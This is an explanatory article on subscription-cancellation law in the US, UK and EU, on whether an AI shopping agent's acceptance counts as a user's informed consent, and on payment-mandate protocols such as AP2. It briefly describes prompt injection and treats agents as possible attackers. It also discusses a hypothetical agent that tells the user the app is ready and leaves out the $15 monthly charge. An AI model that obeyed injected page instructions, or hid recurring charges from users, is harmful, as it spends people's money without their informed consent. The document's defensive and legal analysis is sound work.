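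Customers who joined online must be able to cancel online. California allows sellers to make a retention offer during cancellation, but they must show a "click to cancel" button at the same time so that customers can skip the offer.

New York City has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as they are to start since 1 October 2026, according to *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026). *New York City Makes It Easy to Cancel Subscriptions* (Bhat, 2026) describes this as the first such rule by a city. It restores, within the city, the best-known part of the rule that the FTC lost in court. A company that sells nationwide may find it cheaper to build one cancellation process for everyone than to check where each customer lives, so strict local rules can also help people elsewhere.

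### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The British rules are in a chapter on subscription contracts in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The government planned to bring the chapter into force in spring 2026 but postponed it to autumn 2026 at the earliest. The Act requires sellers to give the key terms together and apart from other information. The customer must expressly acknowledge that the contract involves a duty to pay.

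British sellers will have to send a reminder before a free or cheap trial turns into a full-price subscription, and then about every six months. Customers will also get two 14-day periods in which they can change their minds. The first begins when the contract starts. The second begins when a trial becomes a paid subscription or when a contract renews for a year or longer. The second period helps people who forget to cancel a trial and notice only when they are charged.

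In the European Union, the Consumer Rights Directive requires the button that places an order to be labeled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. The trader must also show the price and other main terms directly before the customer presses it. If the trader does not label the button properly, the contract does not bind the customer, who can refuse to pay without a regulator's help. Amazon's customers, by contrast, needed the FTC to spend two years in court.

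EU customers can usually withdraw from an online contract within 14 days. Since 19 June 2026, traders have had to provide an online function for this, with a label such as "withdraw from contract here". The customer enters a name and enough detail to identify the contract, then presses a second button to confirm. The function covers only withdrawal within the allowed period. To cancel a subscription later, customers depend on national law, such as Germany's requirement that sellers provide a cancellation button.

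In October 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that customers who start a free trial have only one right to withdraw, at the start, if the trader told them clearly that the trial would become a paid subscription. The case concerned Sofatutor, a learning website with a 30-day trial, so the 14-day withdrawal period ended before the first payment was due. The British law would give the same customer a second right to withdraw.

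The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that would cover dark patterns, subscriptions and other subjects. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter. The Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so sellers are unlikely to face new duties under it for some years.

| Law | Disclosure before sign-up | Form of consent | Notice before renewal | Cancelling |
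|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: ROSCA, online sales | All material terms, before the seller obtains billing details | Express informed consent before the charge | None | Simple mechanisms for stopping charges |
| US: 1973 rule, prenotification plans | Seven terms | No particular form | Before each selection, with ten days to refuse | Seller must honour written requests after any minimum purchase |
| US: 2024 rule, vacated | Key terms beside the consent button | Separate consent to the negative option | None | At least as easy as signing up |
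| California | Renewal terms close to the request for consent | Express affirmative consent to those terms | Yearly, and before price changes and the renewal of long first terms | Online for online customers, with a cancel button beside any retention offer |
| UK: 2024 Act | Key terms together, apart from other information | Express acknowledgement of the duty to pay | Before a trial converts, then about every six months | Straightforward and available online, with 14-day cooling-off periods |
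| European Union | Main terms directly before the order | A button that states the duty to pay | No general duty | Online withdrawal for 14 days, then national law |

### Objections from business

Businesses object first to the cost. In the hearings on the click-to-cancel rule, the cable companies' trade association estimated that complying would cost each major operator $12 million to $25 million. The FTC replied that it estimated the benefits to be at least seven times the costs. It had also said in its proposal that most sellers already did much of what the rule required.

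The administrative law judge pointed out that if nearly all businesses already complied, as the FTC argued, the abuses could hardly be as widespread as the agency said. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because a seller can technically have a cancel page that still wears people down. But replacing such a page costs money, and the FTC should have counted that cost from the beginning. Its estimate that the benefits were seven times the costs may be correct, but businesses saw it too late to challenge it before the vote, and the court treated that as the central problem.

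The second objection is that the FTC lacked the power to make such a broad rule. Congress allows the agency to make rules only against practices that it defines "with specificity" and has reason to believe are "prevalent". The businesses that sued called the rule a "one-size-fits-all regulation of all recurring subscriptions everywhere". Melissa Holyoak, the other commissioner who voted against it, argued that the FTC had taken complaints from a few industries and applied them to the whole economy. According to the Eighth Circuit, the agency replied that the rule targeted clearly defined contracts and practices, and that it had dozens of enforcement cases, consumer complaints and economic studies to show how common the abuses were.

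The objection is strongest against the ban on misrepresenting any material fact. The ban covered the product itself as well as the subscription, so a false statement about a vitamin pill could have led to penalties under a subscription rule. The law firm Steptoe criticises this as a dramatic expansion of the FTC's power to seek penalties in *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026). The agency could drop that part without weakening the duties on consent and cancellation, which are harder to attack as vague because they resemble what ROSCA has required online since 2010.

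Holyoak also feared that companies would stop offering automatic renewal even where customers like it. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, has said that negative options can lower transaction costs and prevent interruptions in service, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026). But none of the laws above bans automatic renewal, and the newspaper experiment suggests that easy cancellation might attract some customers who now avoid automatic renewal.

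### Rules for a person at a screen

Legislators wrote these duties for a customer who looks at a page, presses a button and reads email. An agent changes how each duty works, even when the seller fully complies.

The Amazon order defines a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that is "easily noticeable and easily understandable by reasonable consumers". Size, colour and position help people who skim a page notice the terms, but they don't help a user whose agent reads the page instead, and the seller has no duty to make sure the agent passes the terms on. A streaming service could show its monthly price in large type beside the button and satisfy every law in the table, and the subscriber could still be unaware of the price because the agent mentioned only that the first month is free.

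Consent rules rely on steps that make customers stop and think about what they are agreeing to, such as a separate tick box, a button that mentions payment or a card number that must be typed again. An agent can complete these steps in a fraction of a second, and the seller ends up with the same record as if the user had done it. Whether the agent's click can count as the user's consent depends on the law of agency, but the extra step no longer warns the user.

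Renewal notices may also never reach the user. A California seller that sends its yearly reminder on time has met the reminder requirement even if only the agent reads it, and no law in the table requires the agent or its provider to forward it.

The rules on cancelling compare how much effort a person needs to sign up with how much a person needs to cancel. If an agent can sign up in three seconds, the seller might argue that a three-minute cancellation process is easy enough for a human, or the user might argue that the agent should be able to cancel in three seconds too. Rules that require sellers to allow cancellation through the same medium as sign-up raise a similar problem. If an agent signed up through a direct software connection to the seller, it is unclear whether a cancel button on the seller's website counts as the same medium. ROSCA requires simple mechanisms "for a consumer"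 to stop recurring charges, but does not specify whether a seller must accept a cancellation from the consumer's software.

These rules probably do not cover some recurring charges. ROSCA applies only to negative options, so it does not cover purchases that an agent schedules, such as the dog food orders. The pet shop has no duty under ROSCA to explain how to stop the orders, and it may not know that a standing instruction exists. If a user pays $20 a month for an agent, ROSCA covers that subscription, but probably not the orders the agent places.

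## Does an agent's acceptance count as the user's consent?

Suppose a user who wants to learn Spanish tells an agent, "Get me a language app." The agent compares several apps and picks one with a seven-day free trial. The seller states clearly on the sign-up page that the trial turns into a $15 monthly subscription. The agent clicks to accept these terms and tells the user that the app is ready. On the eighth day the seller charges the user's card, and a year of lessons will cost $180 if nobody cancels.

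Whether the seller may keep the money depends on whether the agent's click created a binding agreement under contract law and whether the user gave informed consent to the charges under consumer law. People often confuse these questions, but a valid contract does not settle the second, because ROSCA and similar laws require informed consent in addition to the elements of a valid contract.

### Does the contract bind the user?

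The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every U.S. state except New York has adopted, settles part of the contract question. It calls a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does an "electronic agent". Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or read the resulting terms. The language app's sign-up page is also automated, so the user's ignorance of the $15 price does not stop a contract from forming.

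Under a similar rule in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not specify when an action is attributable. It also leaves in place the disclosures that other laws require sellers to make to consumers, so a seller cannot use E-SIGN to get around ROSCA.

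Section 10 of UETA lets people undo some errors. Someone who orders 11 lamps instead of one from an automated shop can cancel the order if the shop offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The buyer must tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. This right probably does not help the language learner, because it covers errors that an individual makes and here a program made the choice. It also would not apply if the sign-up page had a confirmation step. The learner could still turn to the ordinary law of mistake, but it seldom helps a person whose mistake the other side had no reason to notice.

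In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on international trade law, approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may choose to enact. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) says the person need not know about the system's individual operations. Courts can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Deployment and benefit point to the learner, but the company that built the agent has much of the control.

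An optional article limits this rule. The seller may not rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. If an agent bought forty annual plans in a minute, the seller ought to suspect a malfunction. One $15 subscription looks like any other order, so the article would give the learner little protection.

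The drafters also considered a rule for deciding what the user of an automated system intended or knew. One suggestion was to look at how the system was programmed and how the user put it into operation, but UNCITRAL left the matter to judges. Consumer protection law also overrides the Model Law wherever the two conflict, so a country that enacts the Model Law will still have to decide what informed consent means when a program accepts for the user.

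### Where software fits badly into agency law

The law of agency governs people and companies that act for someone else, whom lawyers call the principal. Although UETA uses the term "electronic agent", a program is not an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary that US courts often follow, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the learner accepted the subscription, using the program as a tool. But ordinary tools do not choose between language apps, and a court deciding what the learner allowed will probably borrow from the rules for human agents.

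An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said and done. A human assistant who had the learner's card could reasonably spend a few dollars on an app. It is less clear that the assistant could start a monthly charge with no end date, and a careful one would ask first. Software has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so a court would have to ask what a sensible assistant would have understood. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the other party, which a program can't do because it has no money.

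Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act. The agent's own assurance is not enough. A seller can cite the user's act of giving the agent a card and a login as grounds for that belief. However, many agents use an ordinary browser, and a seller that did not know it was dealing with an agent could not have believed anything about the agent's authority. Retailers may prefer to settle the matter in advance, and Target already treats an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026).

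A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, but only if they know the important facts. Lawyers call this ratification. A learner who does a lesson every day believing the app is free has not ratified the $15 charge. If the learner sees the charge on a statement and keeps doing the lessons, the seller has a much better argument that the learner ratified it.

Under the doctrine of imputed knowledge, the law treats a principal as knowing what the agent learned while acting for them, even if the agent never passed it on. Otherwise people could avoid being held to know inconvenient facts by having an agent receive them. The doctrine assumes that agents normally report what matters, which human agents have a duty to do, but a program reports whatever its provider built it to report.

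The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars that drafts proposals for European law, suggests a narrower rule in its *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, published in December 2023. It proposes that when an assistant looks for information beyond what the seller provides, that information should count as the consumer's only if the consumer can access it, for example in a log.

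Some of these difficulties would shrink if the law treated the agent provider as the user's agent, because a company can owe duties and pay compensation. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) advises providers to weigh the advantages of acting as an agent or as an independent contractor. It adds that some providers may instead argue that users take every action themselves and the company only supplies access and infrastructure. Providers have reason to prefer that argument because it leaves users responsible for everything the software does.

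The learner therefore probably has a contract with the seller. The learner's best argument against it is that the agent lacked actual authority, since "get me a language app" mentions neither money nor repeated payments.

### Is a general delegation enough?

On the most permissive view of consent, a user who gives an agent a task agrees to whatever terms the agent accepts while carrying it out. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording the terms that agents accept, adopts this view at Level 1, its most basic level. At that level, an agent that finds a seller's terms and goes ahead with the transaction has given "affirmative consent". On this view, the learner would have consented to the $15 a month.

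People already delegate this way. An executive whose assistant books a hotel is bound by the cancellation terms, and customers who click "I agree" without reading the terms are usually bound too. If the law accepts consent from people who haven't read the terms, it seems odd to reject consent given through an agent that has read them in full.

But the legal support for this view concerns only whether a contract was formed. The Legal Context Protocol's *Examples* page cites section 14 of UETA, which allows a contract to form even if nobody knew its terms. A contract formed under that section therefore doesn't show that the user was informed. Even on the contract question, the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* acknowledges that no binding authority has decided whether an agent's transaction at this level commits the user.

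In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), an essay on medical ethics, the philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that a person can consent to one thing without consenting to what it entails, if they do not see the connection. The learner agreed to get a language app but did not know that this one entailed a monthly charge. The learner also set no budget, and PYMNTS notes that even a traveller who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice within it.

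General consent can still be real consent. Someone who says "pick any app, I don't mind if it renews, just keep it under $200 a year" has knowingly left the details open and cannot fairly complain when the agent fills them in. Consent depends on whether the user knew that the task could include recurring charges, and nothing in the learner's five words suggests that they did.

### Must the user accept every recurring commitment in person?

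A stricter view is that the agent may search, compare and fill in forms, but must leave the final acceptance to the user. Consumer groups come closest to this view. DECO, a Portuguese consumer organisation, warns in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025) that people are often unaware that a chatbot or virtual assistant has concluded a contract, and calls for explicit consent mechanisms suited to digital settings. A separate human click for each subscription would be the simplest such mechanism, though DECO does not say that every subscription needs one.

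On this view, the seller may not charge the learner, because only the agent accepted. If the agent had stopped to display "free for seven days, then $15 a month until you cancel" and the learner had pressed a button to accept, the learner's consent would be hard to dispute. This arrangement fits ROSCA's requirement of express informed consent better than any other.

Yet a user's own click is weak evidence of consent to the recurring charge if the approval screen shows only the trial's $0 total. The stricter view also makes people repeat decisions they have already made. A user who has chosen an app at $15 a month and told the agent to subscribe learns nothing from a screen that repeats those facts. For the monthly dog food order, having to accept each time would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

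Sellers might themselves require users to accept terms personally. *When AI Clicks “Pay”*, a note from the American law firm Sheppard Mullin, advises merchants to make sure either that a human is agreeing to their terms, for instance with a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), or that the user has expressly authorized the agent to accept them. The European Law Institute would discourage the first method. It argues that sellers should not obstruct consumers' AI assistants without good reason, and that the law should presume that a contract term banning such assistants is unfair. A CAPTCHA would also be crude protection for the learner, since it shows that a person was present but not that the person saw the price.

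### Instructions that name the recurring terms

Sheppard Mullin's alternative suggests a position between the other two, in which a standing instruction could be enough if it names the recurring terms the agent may accept. Suppose the learner had said: "Get me a language app. You can take a free trial if it costs no more than $15 a month afterwards. Cancel it if I don't open the app for 30 days." The learner would then have known that the charge repeats, how large it could be and what would end it. The instruction would not name the seller, but the learner would have made the decisions that cost money. The original instruction fails this test because it names none of these terms.

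An instruction can name specific terms and still be broad. "Accept any subscription up to $200 a month" gives a price and a period but covers products the user has never thought about. An instruction can also omit something that matters, such as whether the price may rise after the first year. The more the user leaves out, the closer the instruction comes to a general delegation.

Courts would also have to decide when an agent has departed from its instruction. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft for contracts between businesses, gives three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The first covers an action outside the limits the parties set in their contract, but a consumer seldom has such a contract with a seller before the agent acts. The second depends on what the parties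 could reasonably expect, and the third on whether the system deviated from the parameters or objectives its user set.

The last two definitions give different answers for the learner. The agent did not deviate from the objective, because the app is a language app. But the learner could say that nobody reasonably expects such a short request to lead to an open-ended monthly charge. A test based only on the user's settings favours sellers and providers when the user specified very little, as people usually do with an assistant. Reasonable expectations are a better measure for consumers but are harder for a seller to predict.

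The European Law Institute has worked out the most detailed scheme for consumers. Its interim report attributes every decision of a digital assistant to the consumer if the consumer has enough control over the assistant. The consumer must be able to set and review the assistant's parameters, suspend it, and approve or object to a contract before it becomes binding. The Institute preferred objection to approval because objection suits automation better. The assistant would send an alert, wait a short time, and conclude the contract unless the consumer objected.

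Members of the European Law Institute adopted the final model rules on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). According to a summary in the Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 requires suppliers to build in either confirmation or objection, or to let consumers opt out entirely. Article 22 limits attribution when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations. These proposed rules bind nobody unless legislators adopt them or companies write them into contracts.

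Two people criticized them at the same event. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried that traders would suffer when an assistant behaved unpredictably, and doubted that treating assistants as tools really differs from treating them as agents. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions might be too rigid and hold back innovation. Tang's worry about fairness is partly justified in the case of the language app. Its seller stated the price clearly, could not see the learner's instruction and would have to cancel a sale that looked normal. But losing a $15 sale in the first month costs the seller little, and a seller that wants certainty can ask for proof of what the user allowed.

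Of the three positions, the one based on named terms is the most convincing. It requires the user to know what makes a subscription different from a single purchase, but it doesn't require a new click when the user has already decided. Its weakness is that the user's instruction may leave out details of the deal the agent finds. With a ceiling of $15 a month, the learner knows the most they could be charged each month, but not that this app charges $12 or keeps the account open for a month after cancellation. The agent can supply those details by reporting the actual terms before the first charge.

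### Has a disclosure read only by software informed anyone?

The language app's seller put the price beside the button, and the user's agent read it. Under the European Law Institute's interpretation, the seller has met its duty to inform the consumer. EU law requires traders to provide information whether or not the consumer reads it, and the Institute considers it irrelevant that a consumer who uses an assistant never sees the page.

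This does not mean that the learner was informed. A clear page is legally sufficient because a person who ignores the price beside a button had a fair chance to notice it. The learner never saw the page. A seller could answer that the learner gave up that chance by sending an agent. This answer works if users can rely on the agent to report prices, since the learner then only had to read the agent's message, but not if the agent reports that the app is ready and leaves out the $15.

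Because the agent read the price, the law could impute that knowledge to the user. That may be right for the contract, where the doctrine protects sellers from customers who plead ignorance. But the duty to obtain informed consent exists to protect the buyer, and if a program's reading could satisfy it, a seller could obtain informed consent from someone who had been told nothing.

A better test is whether the recurring price reached the user before the first charge, through the seller's page or any other channel. A message from the agent such as "Free for seven days, then $15 a month. Shall I cancel on day six?" would inform most people better than the seller's page.

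The Institute also discusses the opposite case, in which the seller hides information and the assistant finds it elsewhere. The consumer might then have no claim for compensation, because the omission did not affect the decision, although regulators could still punish the seller. This treats the consumer as having known what the assistant found, which would be fair only if the assistant acted on the information or passed it on.

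### Is silence after a renewal notice consent?

A year later, the app's seller emails a reminder that the subscription will renew. The agent sorts the inbox and files the message, the learner never sees it, and nobody replies.

Silence can express consent, but only under certain conditions. The philosopher A. John Simmons set out some of them in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), which examines whether citizens tacitly consent to their government. People must know that they can now object and how long they have to do so. Objecting must be reasonably easy and must not harm them too much. If a chair proposes to move a meeting and no one objects, the board members in the room have consented to the move, but a member who was out of the room has not. The learner is in the same position as the absent member.

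The agent's silence differs from the learner's because a program has no wishes of its own to express. By staying silent, though, it can carry out a decision the user has already made. If a user has said "renew unless the price goes up by more than 10%" and the price rises by 4%, the agent follows the instruction by staying silent. In the language app case, the user had made no such decision.

Sellers usually don't need to rely on the user's silence. Under ROSCA, valid consent at the start covers later charges, so a learner who knowingly accepted the $15 a month remains bound even if the agent never shows them the reminders. If the learner never gave informed consent, a year of unread notices does not amount to consent, just as a person cannot ratify a charge they do not know about. The notice matters most when it announces a change. Someone who agreed to $15 has not agreed to $22, so a seller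 that relies on a notice of the new price has a weak claim to consent if the user neither saw the notice nor gave an instruction that covers the increase.

The objection window that the European Law Institute favours meets Simmons's conditions better than a filed email does, because the alert goes to the consumer and states what is about to happen. But it still counts inaction as agreement, and most unwilling subscribers in the newspaper experiment failed to act in any given month. An alert on a phone is harder to miss than a renewal date, but a short window could close while the consumer is asleep. That risk may be acceptable for a one-time purchase that the consumer can return. For a new subscription, silence at the start would lead to a series of charges that also depend on silence, so it is reasonable to ask the consumer to approve it with a single tap.

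### What does the Legal Context Protocol prove?

Disputes of this kind depend on evidence of what the seller offered and what the agent accepted. The Legal Context Protocol, maintained by the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger, is meant to provide some of that evidence. Contributors include Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair. The seller publishes a small file at a fixed web address, containing the location of the terms and their digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single letter. The agent downloads the terms, calculates their fingerprint, and can go ahead if it matches the one in the file. The fingerprint accompanies the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.

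The protocol has four levels. At the first level, the agent can find the terms but has no proof of which version applied. The second adds the fingerprint, which prevents either side from substituting another document later. At the third, the agent signs the fingerprint with a cryptographic key to record acceptance. The fourth adds contact details, a dispute procedure and a way to return purchases.

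PYMNTS reports that the protocol also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, but the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes it as an audit trail that does not slow or block a deal. A worked example in the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* suggests where the confusion comes from. A company's purchasing agent tries to commit to spending $25,000 a year, but the company's own policy requires human approval above $10,000, so its software stops and asks for it. The buyer's own rule caused the halt, so a buyer without one would not get it.

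In the same example, the agent accepts a recurring plan without asking anyone. The policy for that plan allows up to $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year. A monthly plan may be easier to leave than an annual commitment, but a threshold applied to each payment separately will tend to miss recurring costs. A free trial followed by $15 a month would fall below almost any threshold.

A record at the second level would settle some disputes about the language app. If the seller later claimed that the price after the trial had always been $25 a month, the learner could produce the original terms. If the seller had hidden the price, the record would preserve evidence of that. But it would not show that the learner had seen any of the terms, and the Legal Context Protocol documentation describes consent at this level as only implied.

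The documentation says that with a signature at the third level, "The buyer cannot later claim no consent was given." This goes too far for consumers. The signature proves that someone or something used the key to accept particular terms at a particular time. If the agent holds the key, the learner can still say that the agent had no permission to accept a subscription and never mentioned the price. The same appendix leaves questions of authority to the courts and acknowledges that consumer protection law can override the recorded terms. It also says that the record "substitutes structural certainty for psychological inquiry", so the record does not show whether the user understood the terms, which is the question in a dispute over informed consent.

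A more useful record would combine the seller's terms, the user's instruction and the message in which the agent reported the deal. The Legal Context Protocol's *Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent* page proposes part of this by pairing its record with a signed mandate of what the consumer authorized. For the language app, the combined record would show the seller's clear price and the learner's five-word instruction, but nothing to connect them.

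## How do payment mandates record what the user allowed?

A bank's computers can't check a purchase against a request like "Get me a language app," so payment mandates are meant to record the request in a form they can check. Before the agent spends anything, it turns the request into limits on sellers, products, amounts and dates, and the user signs them. Payment companies can then compare each purchase with the signed limits without having to trust the agent.

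Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It has since handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for signing in without passwords. Version 0.2 works well for a single purchase but poorly for ordinary instructions about repeat purchases.

### How AP2 handles a purchase

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate states what the agent may buy, and the seller checks it. The payment mandate states how the agent may pay, and the payment companies check it. When a user delegates a purchase, both begin as open mandates, which set limits on future purchases. The agent later turns them into closed mandates for one finished purchase.

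A user who is present at checkout can skip the open mandates and sign the finished purchase directly. If the agent is to buy dog food while the user is at work, the purchase takes seven steps:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate from the user's instruction.
2. A separate approval screen, which AP2 calls the trusted surface, shows both drafts to the user. The user confirms with, for example, a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. Each mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so another program that steals it cannot use it.
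3. When the food runs low, the agent fills a basket at a pet shop, and the shop signs a description of the order.
4. The agent writes closed versions of both mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Both contain the digital fingerprint of the shop's order, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket.
5. The company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates. If the payment is within the limits, the wallet issues a payment token for this order.
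6. The shop compares the order with the checkout mandates, and its payment company checks that the token belongs to the order.
7. The shop and its payment company send back signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets the shop, its payment company and the wallet use language models to communicate, but requires ordinary code on the trusted surface. A language model there could show the user one set of limits and sign another. Ordinary code must also do all the checking, whichever company is responsible for it. If the code finds a limit it does not recognize, it must treat the purchase as failing the check, and the seller can then ask the user to return and approve the finished order personally.

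AP2's designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in a web page or message as if they came from its user. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker and rely on the signed limits to contain the damage. A deceived agent with an $80 limit can waste $80 on bad dog food but cannot empty the account. If the signed limits are looser than the user's instruction, however, the agent can waste more than the user meant to allow.

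An open mandate can be signed with the user's own key or with the agent provider's. In the first case, the user holds a credential from an outside issuer, and the trusted surface signs with it. In the second, the provider shows the approval screen inside its own app and signs with the company's key. The provider must keep this key away from the agent, but sellers and payment companies have to trust the provider's claim that the user approved. In a dispute over what the user approved, the main evidence would come from a company with an interest in the outcome.

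### What limits can a payment mandate contain?

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of constraint. Some restrict which sellers the agent may pay or which cards it may use. Four others matter most for repeat purchases. A payment must satisfy every constraint the mandate contains.

An amount range sets the maximum and, optionally, the minimum for a single payment in a named currency. The wallet can check this range using only the current payment.

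A budget caps the total of all payments under the mandate. The checker adds each new payment to the earlier ones and approves it if the sum does not exceed the budget.

A recurrence limit lets the agent use the same mandate more than once. The user chooses a frequency, such as WEEKLY, MONTHLY or ON_DEMAND, and can also set a maximum number of payments. A payment passes if enough time has gone by since the last one and the agent has not reached the maximum.

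An execution date limit sets the earliest and latest dates on which the agent may pay. A payment with no date counts as immediate.

### Eighty dollars of dog food a month

The dog food instruction was to reorder when the food runs low but spend at most $80 a month. No single AP2 payment mandate can express this exactly, because the budget covers the mandate's whole life and does not reset each month. The table shows how close different settings come.

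| Settings | Two $40 orders in January? | One $80 order in January? | Most the agent can spend in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONTHLY, $80 per order | No | Yes | $80 |
| BIWEEKLY, $40 per order | Yes, if two weeks apart | No | $120 |
| ON_DEMAND, $80 per order, $960 in total | Yes | Yes | $960 |
| Twelve one-month mandates, ON_DEMAND, $80 each | Yes, under the payment limits | Yes | $80 |

The obvious choice, MONTHLY, permits only one order a month. If the dog eats a $40 bag of food every two weeks, the mandate blocks the second bag even though the two bags would cost exactly $80.

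BIWEEKLY allows both bags, assuming it means every two weeks rather than twice a week. However, orders on the 1st, 15th and 29th of January would cost $120. The $40 cap also prevents the agent from buying one large bag for $80.

ON_DEMAND removes the waiting time between orders. With a cap of $80 per order and a budget of $960, the yearly total is right, but the agent could place all twelve $80 orders in January. Users may not notice this on the approval screen, because twelve times $80 is $960 and someone who checks the arithmetic will probably conclude that the agent understood the instruction.

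Twelve separate payment mandates, one for each month, come much closer to enforcing an $80 monthly limit. Each has a budget of $80, can be reused on demand and allows payments only in its own month. An order in January can pass only under the January mandate, because the date falls outside the other windows. Two $40 orders use up that month's budget, so a third fails. The user does not have to approve twelve times, since AP2 lets an agent request several mandates at once.

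The payment mandates therefore express the spending cap correctly, at least for a year, but the checkout mandates do not provide for repeat orders. Each open payment mandate must refer to one particular open checkout mandate. If that checkout mandate calls for two bags, the agent must buy both at once, because the method for checking items "does not support splitting" a mandate across several checkouts. If it calls for one bag, each order matches, but the agent has to present the same checkout mandate twice.

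AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the earlier attempt was rejected. Taken literally, this rule would block the second bag in January and every other repeat purchase the recurrence limit is meant to allow, which the drafters presumably did not intend. Another passage has the agent narrow an open mandate after a successful purchase, "often preventing future presentations entirely", so some mandates should remain usable. But companies that build on AP2 cannot tell from the text whether these can include checkout mandates.

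The user could avoid reuse by signing a separate pair of mandates for each bag. They would then have to predict the number of orders, and nothing would enforce the $80 total, because a budget cannot cover several payment mandates.

The checkout mandate must also list acceptable products by identifier. If the shop replaces a 10-kilogram bag with a 9-kilogram one under a new product number, the agent cannot buy it. None of the mandates has a field for the condition that the food must be running low, so an agent that spends $80 every month stays within the signed limits even if the user still has unopened bags.

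AP2 requires monthly payments to be far enough apart but does not specify the number of days. A wallet that requires 30 days will usually block an order on 15 March if there was one on 15 February. Dakota, a payments company with its own spending mandates, gives this problem as a reason for using calendar months. Its months begin and end in Coordinated Universal Time, so when a customer one hour ahead makes a payment at 00:25 on 1 August, it counts towards July. The rule is clear, but it could surprise a customer whose August budget looks untouched.

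### Renewing unless the price rises more than 10%

Suppose a software plan costs $100 a year and the user has told the agent to renew it unless the price goes up by more than 10%. If the limit is based on the original price, the agent can pay at most $110 in any later year. A mandate can record this limit as an annual recurrence with an amount cap of $110.

If the user limits each price rise to 10% of the previous year's price, a $100 plan can cost up to $110 after one rise, $121 after two and $133.10 after three. AP2's amount range contains a fixed number, so it cannot express a limit that depends on what the user paid last time.

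Signing three mandates in advance, with caps of $110, $121 and $133.10 for successive years, would not enforce the relative rule. If the price stays at $100 for two years and then jumps to $133.10, the third mandate would allow a 33% rise, which the user's instruction forbids. To follow the rule, someone has to calculate a new cap each year from the last payment. The user could sign that cap, or the industry could add a new kind of limit that refers to the last payment. AP2 lets anyone define new limits by specifying the data they contain and how to check them. But software must treat any limit it does not recognize as failing, so the new limit would work only with companies that have adopted it.

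In addition, both versions can enforce the 10% rule only if the agent buys each year's licence itself. When the seller schedules the renewal, the agent does not present a mandate, and nobody compares the new price with the user's limit. AP2 has mandates for buying and paying but none for cancelling, so it cannot record "cancel if the price exceeds $110".

### What stops the seller from charging again?

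The recurrence limit, called "agent recurrence" in full, restricts only how often the agent may reuse a mandate. Suppose the person learning Spanish had signed a mandate for a single payment of up to $15. The agent starts the free trial, and the closed payment mandate records a payment of $0, which is within the limit. The closed mandate has no field for the $15 monthly price that begins on the eighth day. The seller's signed order may state that price, but AP2 leaves the contents of the order to other standards.

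AP2 gives the user some protection against later charges. The wallet should release a payment token only after checking the final payment mandate, and the token should work only for that transaction. If a seller tries to use it again on the eighth day, the charge should fail.

However, a subscription business cannot operate with a token that stops working after one payment. It will ask the agent to provide a durable token or save a card in the user's account. If the agent agrees, later charges depend on that second permission, and the mandate's recurrence limit does not restrict them. Subscription law still requires informed consent, but the payment company has no signed limit to check those charges against.

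Wallets could close this gap by issuing a durable token only after the user signs the amount, frequency and end date of the seller's charges. AP2 already has fields for all three, but they apply to payments that the agent starts.

### Expiry, units and counting

AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to complete its task. In its worked example, a mandate for a pair of gold trainers expires after an hour. A mandate signed in January for December's dog food would have to last almost a year. AP2 permits this because the task takes that long, but the user has much more time to change their mind or stop needing the food. AP2's documentation also calls mandates "long-lived" and advises providers to show users their active mandates and notify them of what the agent does.

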